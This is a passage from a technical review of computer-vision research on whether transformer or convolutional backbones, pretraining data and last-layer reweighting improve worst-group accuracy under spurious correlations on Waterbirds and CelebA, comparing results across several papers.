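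$$\text{consistency}=\frac{\sum_i \mathbb{1}[f(x_i)=f(\bar{x}_i)=y_i]}{\sum_i \mathbb{1}[f(x_i)=y_i]}.$$

Consistency is calculated only on images that the network classified correctly before the background was changed. DeiT-B's consistency of 71.9% means that it misclassified 28% of those images after the change, compared with 6% for ViT-B.

The consistency comparison is the most direct causal evidence in the paper because the bird stays fixed and only the scene changes. Consistency rose by 10 to 15 points in the three BiT pairs, which supports a large effect of pretraining data. The comparison gives less support to a general advantage of transformers, since ViT-B leads BiT-M-R50x3 by 8.8 points in worst-group accuracy but by only 1.0 point in consistency.

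Consistency is also a limited measure, since a network that called every bird a landbird would score 100%. The score pools all birds, of which more than three quarters are landbirds, so it can miss a problem specific to waterbirds. The test also probably reuses training birds, because the researchers made 11,788 pairs, which is exactly the number of images in the training, validation and test sets combined, according to the split sizes in *Change is Hard* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023). A network may give more stable answers for birds it has memorized than for new ones.

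The researchers also tested the Waterbirds networks on land and water scenes with no bird in them. They computed a confidence-like score for each image and used AUROC to measure how well it separated these scenes from Waterbirds images. AUROC is the probability that a random bird image scores higher than a random empty scene, so 50% is chance. ViT-B reached 91.0% and BiT-M-R50x3 only 59.0%.

The ranking does not match worst-group accuracy (WGA), so this result may not mean that the BiT responds mainly to scenery. ViT-Ti separated the images better than BiT-M-R50x3 (71.6%) despite a WGA almost 9 points lower, and BiT-M-R50x1 did better than the larger BiT (63.4%). The score reflects how confident a network is on unfamiliar images, which can vary for reasons unrelated to the choice between waterbird and landbird.

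### Attention maps, masks and missing minority images

Ghosal and colleagues suspected that attention helps a transformer find the bird in an image. A ViT-B/16 splits a 384-by-384-pixel image into 576 patches, and each layer has a matrix of attention weights between them. The researchers multiplied these matrices across layers, a method known as attention rollout, and marked the patches that received the most attention. In their example images, even for a waterbird on land, patches across the picture attended most to the same few places, such as the bird's beak, claws and plumage.

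The later journal version, *Are Vision Transformers Robust to Spurious Correlations?* (Ghosal and Li, 2023), added attention maps for ViT-Ti. This weaker network attended to the bird on majority images but mostly to the background on minority images. Attention thus varies with accuracy across the two ViTs, but the maps cannot establish which causes the other. They cover selected images, and attention rollout tracks where information flows, not how it affects the predicted label.

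The attention maps also cannot explain an advantage over convolutional networks, which have no attention weights to compare. For BiT-S-R50x1, Ghosal and Li used GradCAM, which highlights the regions that most influence the output, and found that the network focused on the background in an image of a waterbird on land. But that network was pretrained on ImageNet-1k and the ViT-B with the well-placed attention was pretrained on ImageNet-21k, so the contrast could be due to the pretraining data.

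The 2022 paper also tested the effect of restricting attention. After ordinary fine-tuning of ViT-B, the researchers added a mask at test time that let each patch attend only to patches within a set distance. The class token, an extra input whose final features determine the label, could still attend everywhere. As this distance shrank, WGA and consistency fell steadily on both Waterbirds and CelebA. At a distance of 2, the network failed completely on the smallest group. The researchers concluded that global attention is crucial to robustness.

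The experiment does not support such a specific conclusion. A network fine-tuned with full attention has not been trained to work without it, and the mask changes the input to every later layer. Almost any damage of this kind would lower accuracy, probably in the hardest group first. A fair test would be to train one network with local attention and another with global attention, then compare their WGA at equal average accuracy.

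Two later results come closer to that. Swin is a transformer that computes attention within local windows and shifts the windows between layers. In Ghosal and Li's experiments, a Swin-Base pretrained on ImageNet-21k reached a WGA of 87.5% on Waterbirds, compared with 82.5% for DeiT-III-Base, which has global attention and nearly the same number of parameters. Global attention is evidently not necessary for a high WGA. The networks in *Inhibited Self-Attention* (2026) use a modified attention mechanism and beat ViT-S/16 on the worst group by a little over 2 points on average. This suggests that attention can matter, but the effect is small compared with the 10-point lead of ViT-S over BiT-M-R50x1.

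Ghosal and colleagues removed waterbirds on land from the training set, leaving as few as 5 of the 56. WGA fell for both ViT-S and BiT-M-R50x1, but it fell faster for BiT and was close to chance once 90% of these images were gone. Because so few images were removed, this is good evidence that both networks depend on the counterexamples they see in fine-tuning.

The researchers went further and concluded that ViTs are more robust because they generalize better from minority images. But the ViT's lead grew as those images were removed, and it should have shrunk if that were the whole explanation. Either ViT-S starts with features that separate the birds better, or it learns more from the 184 images of landbirds on water that remained in the training set.

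### Grey hair instead of blond hair

The paper's CelebA results should be read separately from those on the usual blond-hair task, because the task here is to recognise grey hair. Gender is the spurious attribute in both tasks. Of the 4,010 training images with grey hair, 3,208 show men, so women make up 20% of the class. In the blond-hair task, men make up 6% of the blond class. The minority group is therefore less rare in the grey-hair task, and WGA is much higher than the roughly 58% that ERM often gives for blond hair.

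| Network pair | ImageNet-1k WGA | ImageNet-21k WGA |
|---|---|---|
| DeiT-B / ViT-B | 88.0% | 94.0% |
| DeiT-S / ViT-S | 87.1% | 91.5% |
| DeiT-Ti / ViT-Ti | 85.7% | 84.6% |
| BiT R50x3 | 88.3% | 89.8% |
| BiT R101x1 | 90.2% (2023: 84.9%) | 89.8% |
| BiT R50x1 | 90.9% (2023: 83.1%) | 87.7% |

In the 2022 figures, ImageNet-21k helped the two larger transformers by 4 to 6 points and made no clear difference to the BiT models, though the smallest BiT did worse with it. The 2023 version changes two of the ImageNet-1k entries, by 5.3 and 7.8 points, and with the new values every BiT gains from the larger set. The averages for those two networks are unchanged, and the text does not mention the revision. Until someone repeats the experiment, these rows are weak support for either pattern. The ViT-Ti result is also uncertain, because the 2022 paper gives 88.6% in the main text, with a standard deviation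 of 3.9 points over three runs, but 84.6% in the appendix.

Later papers have repeated these numbers without mentioning that the task changed. *Single-weight Model Editing for Post-hoc Spurious Correlation Neutralization* (2025) lists ViT-B's 94.1% as an ERM baseline labelled only "CelebA". A reader who compares it with a blond-hair result would credit the backbone with a gain that comes mostly from an easier task.

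### Twelve pairs in the journal version

Ghosal and Li replaced the awkward DeiT-to-ViT comparison with model families in which the same architecture was pretrained on each dataset. They added Swin, ConvNeXt and DeiT-III, a later DeiT with a revised training recipe, and kept the BiT results. All the networks in the table fit the Waterbirds training set perfectly. The last column gives the gain expected from the change in average accuracy, based on the BiT line above.

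| Network | ImageNet-1k average / WGA | ImageNet-21k average / WGA | Gain in WGA | Predicted gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeiT-III-Base | 91.6% / 69.6% | 95.7% / 82.5% | 12.9 | 10.4 |
| DeiT-III-Medium | 93.2% / 69.8% | 94.2% / 80.8% | 11.0 | 2.5 |
| DeiT-III-Small | 90.6% / 65.1% | 93.6% / 76.2% | 11.1 | 6.8 |
| Swin-Base | 92.3% / 61.7% | 95.7% / 87.5% | 25.8 | 8.8 |
| Swin-Small | 93.1% / 62.5% | 94.8% / 83.2% | 20.7 | 4.4 |
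| Swin-Tiny | 91.3% / 50.7% | 93.9% / 78.5% | 27.8 | 6.1 |
| BiT R50x3 | 87.0% / 60.3% | 94.9% / 80.5% | 20.2 | 17.1 |
| BiT R101x1 | 87.3% / 64.9% | 94.1% / 77.5% | 12.6 | 14.4 |
| BiT R50x1 | 86.3% / 63.5% | 92.1% / 75.1% | 11.6 | 11.3 |
| ConvNeXt-B | 87.3% / 66.1% | 93.1% / 76.7% | 10.6 | 11.9 |
| ConvNeXt-S | 86.4% / 67.6% | 92.5% / 74.2% | 6.6 | 12.1 |
| ConvNeXt-T | 85.1% / 63.2% | 90.3% / 69.6% | 6.4 | 9.4 |

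All twelve networks have higher worst-group accuracy with ImageNet-21k pretraining, by 6 to 28 points. For Waterbirds, this is much stronger evidence than the 2022 paper provided, although the models in each pair still differ in several ways. ImageNet-21k has more images, more classes and more kinds of birds, and the developers may have trained the models for different lengths of time.

Outside the BiT family, only the transformers gain more worst-group accuracy than the line predicts, while ConvNeXt gains less. DeiT-III-Medium improves by 1.0 point in average accuracy and 11.0 points in worst-group accuracy. Swin's gains exceed the prediction by 16 to 22 points. The 2.5-point excess of DeiT-III-Base means little, because the BiT gains differ from their predictions by up to 3.1 points even though the line was fitted to those same networks. The transformers pretrained on ImageNet-1k are unusual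 in combining high average accuracy with poor worst-group accuracy. With ImageNet-21k, all nine networks outside the BiT family lie within 5 points of the line, whatever their architecture. ConvNeXt trails transformers of similar size here mainly because its average accuracy is lower, and Izmailov and colleagues found a ConvNeXt that matched a transformer.

The new families also qualify the claim about size. With ImageNet-21k, WGA rises at every step in all four families. With ImageNet-1k, it rises only from the smallest network to the middle one. The largest network scores below the next largest in all seven ImageNet-1k families that the two versions cover: the four in the table, the original DeiT, the Pyramid Vision Transformer (57.5% to 56.9%) and the Robust Vision Transformer (67.8% to 66.5%). Each drop is between 0.2 and 4.6 points and could be noise, but a drop in all seven families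 suggests that ImageNet-1k networks stop improving on Waterbirds at a moderate size.

The Robust Vision Transformer was designed to withstand image corruption and adversarial attacks, but this robustness did not carry over to images with misleading backgrounds, where its best WGA is below that of a DeiT-III-Medium pretrained on the same dataset.

### The training recipe as a rival explanation

The journal version replaces the original DeiT results with DeiT-III results, which change the conclusion about architecture. DeiT-B scored 44.6% on the worst group, while DeiT-III-Base scores 69.6% with the same pretraining set and almost the same number of parameters. The small versions score 46.7% and 65.1%, respectively. The better training recipe thus raised worst-group accuracy by 18 to 25 points, compared with the 18.9-point gap between DeiT-B and BiT-S-R50x1. That gap is no longer good evidence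 against transformers, and Ghosal and Li conclude only that both kinds of network have limited robustness after pretraining on ImageNet-1k.

Augmentation during fine-tuning can matter just as much. Ghosal and Li tried Mixup, which blends two images and their labels; CutMix, which pastes a rectangle from one image into another and mixes the labels by area; and RandAugment, which applies random distortions.

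| Fine-tuning augmentation | DeiT-III-Small, WGA | BiT-M-R50x1, WGA |
|---|---|---|
| default | 76.2% | 75.1% |
| Mixup | 79.6% | 62.8% |
| CutMix | 77.6% | 40.8% |
| RandAugment | 81.2% | 78.7% |

CutMix slightly improves the transformer's worst-group accuracy and lowers the BiT's by 34 points. The drop may occur because a pasted rectangle often contains only background but is still assigned part of the bird's label. The transformer's advantage is 37 points when both networks are fine-tuned with CutMix and about 1 point with the default.

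In *Spurious Privacy Leakage in Neural Networks*, Zhang, Pang and Mauw (2025) tried to compare architectures on equal terms. They fine-tuned eight networks with 20 to 30 million parameters, all pretrained on ImageNet-1k, searched the same grid of fine-tuning settings for each, and averaged the results over 16 seeds.

| Type | Network | Average accuracy | WGA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional | ResNet-50 | 81.1% | 34.4% |
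| Convolutional | BiT-S | 79.9% | 42.4% |
| Convolutional | ConvNeXt-T | 83.4% | 47.7% |
| Convolutional | ConvNeXtV2-T | 84.0% | 51.9% |
| Transformer | ViT-S | 80.8% | 43.7% |
| Transformer | Hiera-T | 82.6% | 43.6% |
| Transformer | DeiT-III-S | 83.7% | 51.5% |
| Transformer | Swin-T | 83.7% | 52.1% |

WGA evidently depends on much more than the type of architecture. The best convolutional network and the best transformer both reach about 52%, while WGA differs by up to 17.5 points among the convolutional networks and 8.5 among the transformers. ResNet-50 and BiT-S are both ResNets, but BiT-S has 8 points higher WGA and slightly lower average accuracy.

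Zhang and colleagues trained each network on half of the data, which left 28 waterbirds on land instead of 56, so their low scores do not contradict the earlier ones. They used half because their method for studying whether an attacker can tell which images a network trained on requires it.

Their criticism of Ghosal and Li is partly right. They object that the transformers had a more elaborate pretraining recipe than BiT, and the DeiT-III results support this. They also report a DeiT-S that beats the earlier figure by 4.7 points, and take this as a sign of a flawed evaluation. But their network is a DeiT-III, while the earlier 46.7% was for the original DeiT-S. The journal version gives 65.1% for DeiT-III-Small, well above their 51.5%. More importantly, all eight networks were pretrained on ImageNet-1k. The 2022 claim that transformers are more robust was about ImageNet-21k pretraining,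 and the same paper had found them less robust after ImageNet-1k pretraining. The equal-treatment experiment therefore refutes the ImageNet-1k finding but doesn't test the ImageNet-21k claim.

Yang and colleagues found similar effects of data and architecture in a broader benchmark. When they compared ResNets with ViTs on several image datasets, the worst-group results were mixed. They report consistent and significant gains from enlarging the pretraining set from ImageNet-1k to ImageNet-21k, and then to SWAG, a much larger collection that uses hashtags as labels.

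## Whether worst-group accuracy follows average accuracy across 78 backbones

A dozen or so networks are too few to show how worst-group accuracy (WGA) changes with average accuracy over the whole range. In 2022, Izmailov and colleagues fine-tuned 78 networks on Waterbirds and 78 on CelebA, using ERM and one set of training settings per dataset. They measured each network's WGA twice, first after fine-tuning and again after retraining the last layer on equal numbers of images from every group. The second figure depends on group labels, so it overstates what a larger backbone achieves by itself, but it helps explain why the first is low.

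### Missing features and badly weighted features

A network can misclassify a waterbird on land because its features contain too little information about the bird, or because its last layer gives the background more weight than the bird even when the features contain enough.

*Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* (Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson, 2022) found that a network's output on a Waterbirds image is roughly the sum of a contribution from the bird and one from the background. Suppose a positive output means "waterbird", the bird contributes +2 and the forest behind it contributes −3. The output is then about −1, so the network predicts "landbird". Halving the weight on the background raises the output to about +0.5, which corrects the prediction. But if the features barely distinguish waterbirds from landbirds, the bird contributes about 0, and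 no choice of last-layer weights can help.

To find out which problem occurs on Waterbirds, the researchers fine-tuned a ResNet-50 on several versions of the dataset and tested it on birds against a plain grey background.

| Training images | WGA, normal test images | WGA, birds on grey |
|---|---|---|
| background matches the label in 50% | 91.9% | 94.7% |
| background matches the label in 95% | 73.8% | 93.7% |
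| background matches the label in 100% | 38.4% | 94.0% |
| birds on grey only | 75.2% | 95.5% |

The network that never saw a mismatched background misclassified most images in its worst group, yet it recognised birds on grey backgrounds almost as well as a network trained only on such images. Its features evidently described the birds well. Some of those features probably came from pretraining on ImageNet, which also contains birds, so the experiment does not show that a network learns to represent birds from fine-tuning on skewed data.

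A second experiment avoids this problem by training a ResNet-20 from scratch on artificial images. The top half of each image shows a handwritten 0 or 1, and the bottom half shows a harder picture (another digit, a garment or a vehicle) that determines the label. When the top half always agreed with the label in training, the networks scored 0% on the worst group. A linear classifier could still identify the bottom picture from the networks' features with high accuracy when it showed a digit or garment, but not when it showed a car or truck. Core features can therefore be missing from a network's features, but in these tests this happened only when the correlation was perfect and the bottom half was much harder than the top.

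### How deep feature reweighting works

Kirichenko and colleagues turned this kind of test into a five-step method, deep feature reweighting (DFR), which Izmailov and colleagues then used to measure the quality of a backbone's features.

1. Fine-tune the whole network on the training set with ERM, without group labels.
2. Discard the last layer and use the rest, the backbone $e$, to compute a feature vector $z_i=e(x_i)$ for each image in the validation set.
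3. Keep all the validation images from the smallest group and draw the same number at random from every other group. This gives 133 images per group on Waterbirds and 182 on CelebA.
4. Fit a new last layer to these images by logistic regression. With labels $y_i=\pm1$, the weights $w$ and the offset $b$ minimize
$$\|w\|_1+c\sum_i\log\left(1+e^{-y_i(w^\top z_i+b)}\right).$$
The first term sets many weights to exactly zero, which matters because there are few images relative to the number of features. The constant $c$ is the only setting to tune, and the researchers chose it on half of the validation set before refitting on all of it.
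5. Repeat the draw and the fit ten times, and average the weights.

In the balanced sample, the background matches the label only half the time, so putting weight on it does not help. WGA after DFR therefore measures how well a linear classifier can identify the type of bird from the features. A network with low WGA before DFR and high WGA afterwards had adequate features but a poor last layer. If WGA stays low, the features are the more likely cause.

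The new layer should be trained on images from outside the training set, because Kirichenko and colleagues found that reusing training images works considerably worse. Memorization is a plausible reason, since a network that fits every training image may have learned features that separate the rare training images but not new ones.

DFR also lowers average accuracy. With a ResNet-50, it raised WGA on Waterbirds from 74.9% to 92.9% but lowered average accuracy from 98.1% to 94.2%. On CelebA, WGA rose from 46.9% to 88.3% and average accuracy fell from 95.3% to 91.3%. Yang and colleagues also found that on CelebA, the precision of the less reliable class, presumably "blond", was 76% with ERM and 63% with DFR. If so, more than a third of the faces that the reweighted classifier labels as blond are not blond.

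### Training methods mostly change the last layer

Before comparing backbones, Izmailov and colleagues kept the ResNet-50 fixed and changed the training method. The table gives WGA before and after DFR.

| Training method | Waterbirds | CelebA |
|---|---|---|
| ERM | 68.9% → 91.1% | 44.0% → 89.4% |
| Equal sampling of groups, early stopping | 77.4% → 90.7% | 83.7% → 89.8% |
| Group DRO, early stopping | 90.7% → 89.9% | 90.6% → 91.1% |

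Before DFR replaces the last layer, Group DRO beats ERM by 22 points on Waterbirds and 47 on CelebA. Afterward, ERM is slightly ahead on Waterbirds and less than 2 points behind on CelebA. Group DRO's advantage thus comes almost entirely from a better last layer rather than better features. Zhang and colleagues also conclude that training methods designed for robustness produce essentially the same features as standard training.

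Five epochs of ERM were enough for near-optimal WGA after DFR, and longer training did not reduce it, even when it lowered WGA before DFR. On CelebA, training without weight decay (a penalty on large weights) gave the lowest WGA before DFR, about 5 points below the best setting, but the highest WGA after DFR.

Yang and colleagues found the same division across datasets with spurious correlations. Balancing the data while training only the last layer raised WGA by 8.1 points on average, whereas balancing it while training the features lowered WGA by 0.3 points. On datasets where some attribute values are rare but not spuriously correlated with the label, balancing the last layer's data did not raise WGA and balancing the features' data raised it by 1.1 points, so DFR's success on Waterbirds and CelebA does not establish a general rule about rare groups.

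### WGA straight after fine-tuning

Izmailov and colleagues' 78 networks range from AlexNet, an early convolutional network, to ConvNeXt XLarge and ViT-Huge. Most were pretrained with labels on ImageNet-1k or ImageNet-21k, and some were pretrained with self-supervision. The paper lists only about 40 combinations of architecture and pretraining, so the 78 presumably include variants, such as different patch sizes, or repeated runs. The points on the plots are therefore not fully independent.

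The researchers plotted worst-group accuracy (WGA) against average accuracy, weighted by each group's share of the training set, and fitted a straight line. The relation was not entirely linear on either dataset. On Waterbirds, many networks had a WGA of about 20% regardless of their average accuracy. On CelebA, the best networks had a WGA between 40% and 50%, with little relation to their average accuracy. The highest WGA on CelebA was 51%, from a ResNet-101 pretrained on ImageNet-1k. Its average accuracy was 95.45%, compared with 96.2% for ConvNeXt XLarge.

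Blond men count so little toward the CelebA average that ConvNeXt XLarge's 0.75-point lead must come almost entirely from the other groups. The 51% is less impressive than it looks because it is the best of 78 results on a group with only 180 test images.

The cluster near 20% worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds may partly reflect poor fine-tuning. The researchers used the same learning rate and weight decay for every network and acknowledge that these settings suit some ViTs badly. The ResNet-50, an ordinary backbone, scored 68.9% with them.

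A straight line is therefore a poor baseline for judging whether a backbone does better than its average accuracy predicts, at least for networks immediately after fine-tuning. In the flat regions, average accuracy predicts almost nothing about worst-group accuracy, and a network's distance from the line depends as much on the shape of the whole plot as on the network. This agrees with the curves that Liang and colleagues found on Waterbirds. The line fitted earlier to six BiT networks fits better because they all scored above 60%, far above the cluster near 20%. Comparing two backbones with nearly equal averages is safer than using their distances from a line through all 78.

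Izmailov and colleagues also trained 40 networks on satellite images grouped by world region. Before any reweighting, WGA rose linearly with average accuracy. The groups in that dataset differ in how common they are, but none combines a label with a misleading cue, so the bend on Waterbirds and CelebA may come from the conflict between the cue and the label.

### WGA after reweighting

After DFR, WGA was highly and almost linearly correlated with average accuracy on both Waterbirds and CelebA, and the networks with the best average accuracy also had the best WGA. A ConvNeXt Large pretrained on ImageNet-21k and then trained further on ImageNet-1k had the highest WGA on both datasets, with 97.2% on Waterbirds and 92.2% on CelebA.

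By this measure, worst-group accuracy in better backbones improves about as much as their average accuracy predicts, so architecture and pretraining explain little beyond what average accuracy already explains. Pretraining still matters a great deal, but it raises average and worst-group accuracy together.

The plot's horizontal axis shows the average accuracy of the network before DFR, and its vertical axis shows the WGA of the same backbone with a new last layer. Because the axes describe different classifiers, the plot does not show effective robustness in the usual sense. The result is better read as evidence that backbones that classify ordinary images well also tend to learn features that represent the bird or the hair colour well. A high correlation over a range that starts at AlexNet is also little help in choosing between two strong backbones a few tenths of a point apart.

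The chest X-ray dataset was the exception. Its task is to detect a collapsed lung, and the misleading cue is a chest drain, which doctors insert as treatment. There are no images of healthy patients with a drain, so the researchers could not balance the groups, and DFR often brought little improvement.

Other reports of a linear relation use averages that give the worst group more weight, which produces some of the correlation. Yang and colleagues found that WGA rises linearly with adjusted accuracy, the plain mean of the group accuracies, across training methods. With four groups, the worst one makes up a quarter of that mean. Zhang and colleagues' 2025 results for eight fine-tuned networks have the same problem. A line fitted to their Waterbirds results accounts for about 62% of the variance in WGA, but their average appears to be the unweighted one. Swin-T leads ResNet-50 by 17.7 points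 in WGA and 2.6 in average accuracy. If waterbirds on land are the worst group for both networks, that group alone accounts for 2.0 of the 2.6 points.

### What the backbone adds and what the group labels add

The 97.2% on Waterbirds combines a strong backbone with group labels. The figures for ResNet-50 help to separate the two contributions.

| | Waterbirds, ResNet-50 | Waterbirds, ConvNeXt Large | CelebA, ResNet-50 | CelebA, ConvNeXt Large |
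|---|---|---|---|---|
| After ERM | 68.9% | 88.9% | 44.0% | at most 51% |
| After ERM and DFR | 91.1% | 97.2% | 89.4% | 92.2% |

On Waterbirds, the larger backbone and the new last layer reduce worst-group error by similar amounts. Replacing the ResNet-50 with the larger backbone, without group labels, reduces the error from 31.1% to 11.1%. Keeping the ResNet-50 and changing only its last layer, with group labels, reduces it to 8.9%. Making both changes reduces it to 2.8%.

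On CelebA, by contrast, none of the 78 backbones exceeded 51% worst-group accuracy without reweighting, while DFR raised even the ResNet-50 to 89.4%. ConvNeXt Large's 2.8-point lead after DFR is weak evidence of a real advantage, because the worst group, blond men, is small and especially because the network was chosen as the best of 78. Scale alone therefore improved accuracy on blond men very little in these experiments, and the features were not the main obstacle.

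Standard methods use the validation set only to choose settings, but DFR also trains on it. The Waterbirds validation set contains 133 waterbirds on land, more than twice the 56 in the training set, and dividing it into groups requires a group label for all 1,199 images. A comparison between one backbone's DFR score and another's ERM score therefore reflects differences in both backbone and data.

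When Yang and colleagues withheld group labels, DFR could balance only the classes. Its WGA was then 89.0% on Waterbirds and 73.7% on CelebA, compared with 91.0% and 90.4% with the labels. Some of the drop may come from model selection, because they chose the settings behind the higher figures by test-set WGA. The drop was probably smaller on Waterbirds because its validation set already shows half of each class on each background, so balancing the classes also balances the groups. In CelebA's validation set, blond women outnumber blond men by 2,874 to 182.

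### What a reweighting score can miss

DFR tests only the information a linear classifier can extract from the last layer's inputs. A network may represent the bird in an earlier layer and lose that information later. In *Not Only the Last-Layer Features for Spurious Correlations*, Hameed, Nanfack and Belilovsky (2024) retrained a classifier on selected features from all layers and reported significant improvements in WGA on several benchmarks. A low DFR score is therefore evidence of a weakness in a backbone's final features, not necessarily in its earlier ones.

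The score also depends on how researchers prepare the features. Whitening makes them uncorrelated and gives them equal variance. *Whitening Improves Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Linear Probes* (2026) reports that whitening before the fit improved DFR's mean group accuracy on Waterbirds. On CelebA, with a self-supervised ViT-B/16, whitening gave no better WGA than only scaling the features to equal variance. Izmailov and colleagues used one fitting procedure for all their backbones, but backbones differ in how many features they have and how strongly those features are correlated. Some of the differences between DFR scores may therefore come from how well the procedure suits each backbone.

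Scores for the same backbone also vary between papers. For a ResNet-50 with DFR on Waterbirds, Kirichenko and colleagues report 92.9%, while Izmailov and colleagues report 91.1% in their table of training methods. A 2-point difference between backbones tested in different papers is therefore very weak evidence that one is better.

### Transformers and convolutional networks

Izmailov and colleagues saw no qualitative difference between transformers and convolutional networks. Their ConvNeXt Large reached a WGA of 88.9% on Waterbirds before DFR, almost the same as the 89.3% that Ghosal and colleagues had reported for ViT-B/16. ConvNeXt Large has more than twice as many parameters as ViT-B/16, but its result shows that a WGA of about 89% does not require attention.

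Yang and colleagues compared ResNets with ViTs, trying 16 random combinations of training settings for each method. They selected models by WGA on the validation set or, without group labels, by the accuracy of the worse class. The table gives their Waterbirds results, except those for CLIP. The DFR results use group labels.

| Network | Pretraining | ERM, selected by WGA | ERM, selected without group labels | DFR |
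|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | labels, ImageNet-1k | 76.5% | 67.0% | 90.2% |
| ResNet-50 | labels, ImageNet-21k | 74.5% | 74.5% | 90.2% |
| ResNet-50 | DINO, ImageNet-1k | 72.9% | 72.9% | 89.1% |
| ResNet-50 | SimCLR, ImageNet-1k | 70.1% | 70.1% | 81.2% |
| ResNet-50 | Barlow Twins, ImageNet-1k | 67.3% | 67.3% | 88.3% |
| ViT-B | labels, ImageNet-1k | 51.2% | 49.4% | 80.4% |
| ViT-B | labels, ImageNet-21k | 69.9% | 69.9% | 87.2% |
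| ViT-B | hashtags, SWAG | 82.7% | 82.7% | 87.5% |
| ViT-B | DINO, ImageNet-1k | 63.9% | 63.9% | 90.2% |

With the same pretraining, ResNet-50 beats the larger ViT-B under ERM in all three comparisons. But the ViT-B pretrained on ImageNet-21k scores 69.9% here, compared with 89.3% in Ghosal and colleagues' experiments. This 19-point difference is larger than most of the differences between architectures within either paper. Fine-tuning settings and image resolution are likely causes, so a ranking of architectures from a single fine-tuning procedure is unreliable.

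The table also qualifies Yang and colleagues' conclusion that larger pretraining sets almost always bring a significant increase. The conclusion clearly holds for ViT-B, which gains 18.7 points from ImageNet-21k and another 12.8 from SWAG. For ResNet-50, ImageNet-21k brings a 7.5-point gain or a 2-point loss, depending on how the researchers selected the model. After DFR, ImageNet-21k makes no difference to ResNet-50, and SWAG adds only 0.3 points to ViT-B. SWAG's large gain under ERM therefore seems to come mostly from a last layer that relies less on the background, rather than from features that represent birds better.

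### Supervised and self-supervised pretraining of the same network

To isolate the effect of the pretraining method, Izmailov and colleagues fine-tuned a ResNet-50 from five starting points: random weights, labelled pretraining, DINO, SimCLR and Barlow Twins. All the pretraining used ImageNet-1k. DINO, another method that needs no labels, trains a network to match the output of a slowly changing copy of itself when the two receive different altered versions of an image.

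Pretraining with labels gave the best results overall, with self-supervised methods close behind. Models trained from random weights did much worse than pretrained ones on Waterbirds, which agrees with what Pham and colleagues had found. The gap was much smaller on CelebA, perhaps because it has 34 times as many training images to learn features from.

Yang and colleagues also concluded that labelled pretraining is usually better, but their Waterbirds results support this only weakly. With ResNet-50, labelled pretraining beats DINO by 3.6 points when they select the model by worst-group accuracy (WGA), but trails it by 5.9 when they select without group labels. Neither difference is reliable, because the WGA of ERM on Waterbirds had a standard deviation of 4.7 points over three seeds in their main benchmark. With ViT-B, DINO beats labelled pretraining on the same images by 12.7 points under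 ERM and by 9.8 after DFR.

SimCLR is 2.8 points ahead of Barlow Twins under ERM but 7.1 points behind after DFR. If the gap after DFR is real, SimCLR's features describe the birds less well, and its small lead under ERM comes from a last layer that happens to rely less on the background. Barlow Twins would then be the better choice for someone who can collect group labels, but without them there would be no clear reason to prefer either model.

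## Frozen backbones and birds already seen in pretraining

A network pretrained on photographs of birds may do well on Waterbirds because it could already tell the species apart. A gain from a better backbone would then partly reflect what the network learned in pretraining, and might not carry over to a task that pretraining covers less well. Freezing the backbone tests this, because Waterbirds images then train only the classifier on top of the pretrained features.

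### Features before and after fine-tuning

Izmailov and colleagues ran this test by applying DFR, which fits a new last layer to group-balanced validation images, to their pretrained backbones before and after fine-tuning.

| Dataset | Backbone | WGA, frozen | WGA, fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | ResNet-50, ImageNet-1k | 88.2% | 92.9% |
| Waterbirds | ConvNeXt Large, ImageNet-21k | 94% | 94.3% |
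| CelebA | best of all backbones | 88.3% | 92.2% |

On Waterbirds, fine-tuning improved most networks little, if at all. The frozen ConvNeXt beat the 91% that group DRO reaches by training a whole ResNet-50 with group labels. Izmailov and colleagues don't find this surprising, since ImageNet-21k has many of the Waterbirds species as classes. If a network has already learned to tell those species apart, the last layer only has to sort them into waterbirds and landbirds. They conclude that Waterbirds should not be a primary measure of how well a method learns features, especially after large-scale pretraining.

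The ConvNeXt leads the ResNet-50 by 5.8 points when both are frozen. Fine-tuning on 4,795 images closes most of that gap, and the remaining 1.4 points could be chance, since each score has a standard error of about 1 point. The paper's best Waterbirds result, 97.2%, came from a ConvNeXt Large with further training on ImageNet-1k. The network that scored 94.3% is the same size, so size can't explain the difference.

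But species labels in pretraining don't always help. In Yang and colleagues' benchmark, pretraining on ImageNet-21k improved a ViT-B after DFR but not a ResNet-50. A ResNet-50 may already learn most of what it can use from the birds in ImageNet-1k.

On CelebA, fine-tuning improved every backbone. This is better evidence that fine-tuning helps than the 3.9-point difference in the table, which compares a frozen ConvNeXt XLarge with a fine-tuned ConvNeXt Large. Izmailov and colleagues also trained linear classifiers to predict the spurious attribute from the features. Fine-tuning made gender harder to predict on CelebA for many backbones, but had no consistent effect on how well the classifiers predicted the background on Waterbirds. Still, 88.3% is a high score for features that were not trained on any CelebA images. Pretraining on ImageNet-21k evidently gives a network a good deal of information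 about hair colour too, so the difference between the two datasets is one of degree.

### DINOv2 from 21 million to 1.1 billion parameters

DINOv2 is a family of vision transformers pretrained without labels, so species names cannot explain its results. Rammohan, Ha and Vondrick (2026), in *A^2*, froze DINOv2 backbones of four sizes and fitted a logistic regression to their features. They used the ordinary Waterbirds training set without group labels, so the classifier was trained on the full 95% correlation between bird and background.

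They also tried three variations. One enlarged each image from 224 to 518 pixels a side before computing the features. Another kept only the central 128 by 128 pixels, about a third of the area. The last replaced the ordinary logistic regression with DFR, still on frozen features.

| Backbone | Parameters | Average, full image | WGA, full image | WGA, enlarged | WGA, centre crop | WGA, DFR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
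| ViT-S | 21M | 88.7% | 72.7% | 81.6% | 78.7% | 90.4% |
| ViT-B | 86M | 94.4% | 84.0% | 89.9% | – | 94.0% |
| ViT-L | 300M | 96.9% | 89.3% | 90.3% | – | 97.1% |
| ViT-G | 1.1B | 97.8% | 92.8% | – | 94.9% | 96.4% |

On full images, WGA rises by 20.1 points from the smallest backbone to the largest. The line fitted earlier to six BiT networks, which predicts WGA from average accuracy, gives 66%, 79%, 86% and 90% for the four sizes, a rise of 23 points. All four backbones beat their predictions, by about 6 points for ViT-S and 3 for ViT-G, but the exact residuals mean little because the line was fitted to fine-tuned networks and the two largest DINOv2 models lie beyond its upper end. There is no sign that robustness grows with size beyond what average accuracy predicts.

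With DFR, the difference between ViT-S and ViT-G shrinks to 6.0 points, and ViT-L scores slightly higher than ViT-G. The small backbone's features therefore contain most of the information needed to recognise the birds, but a classifier trained on skewed data uses it poorly. Group-balanced data helps less as the backbone grows, adding 17.7 points for ViT-S and 3.6 for ViT-G.

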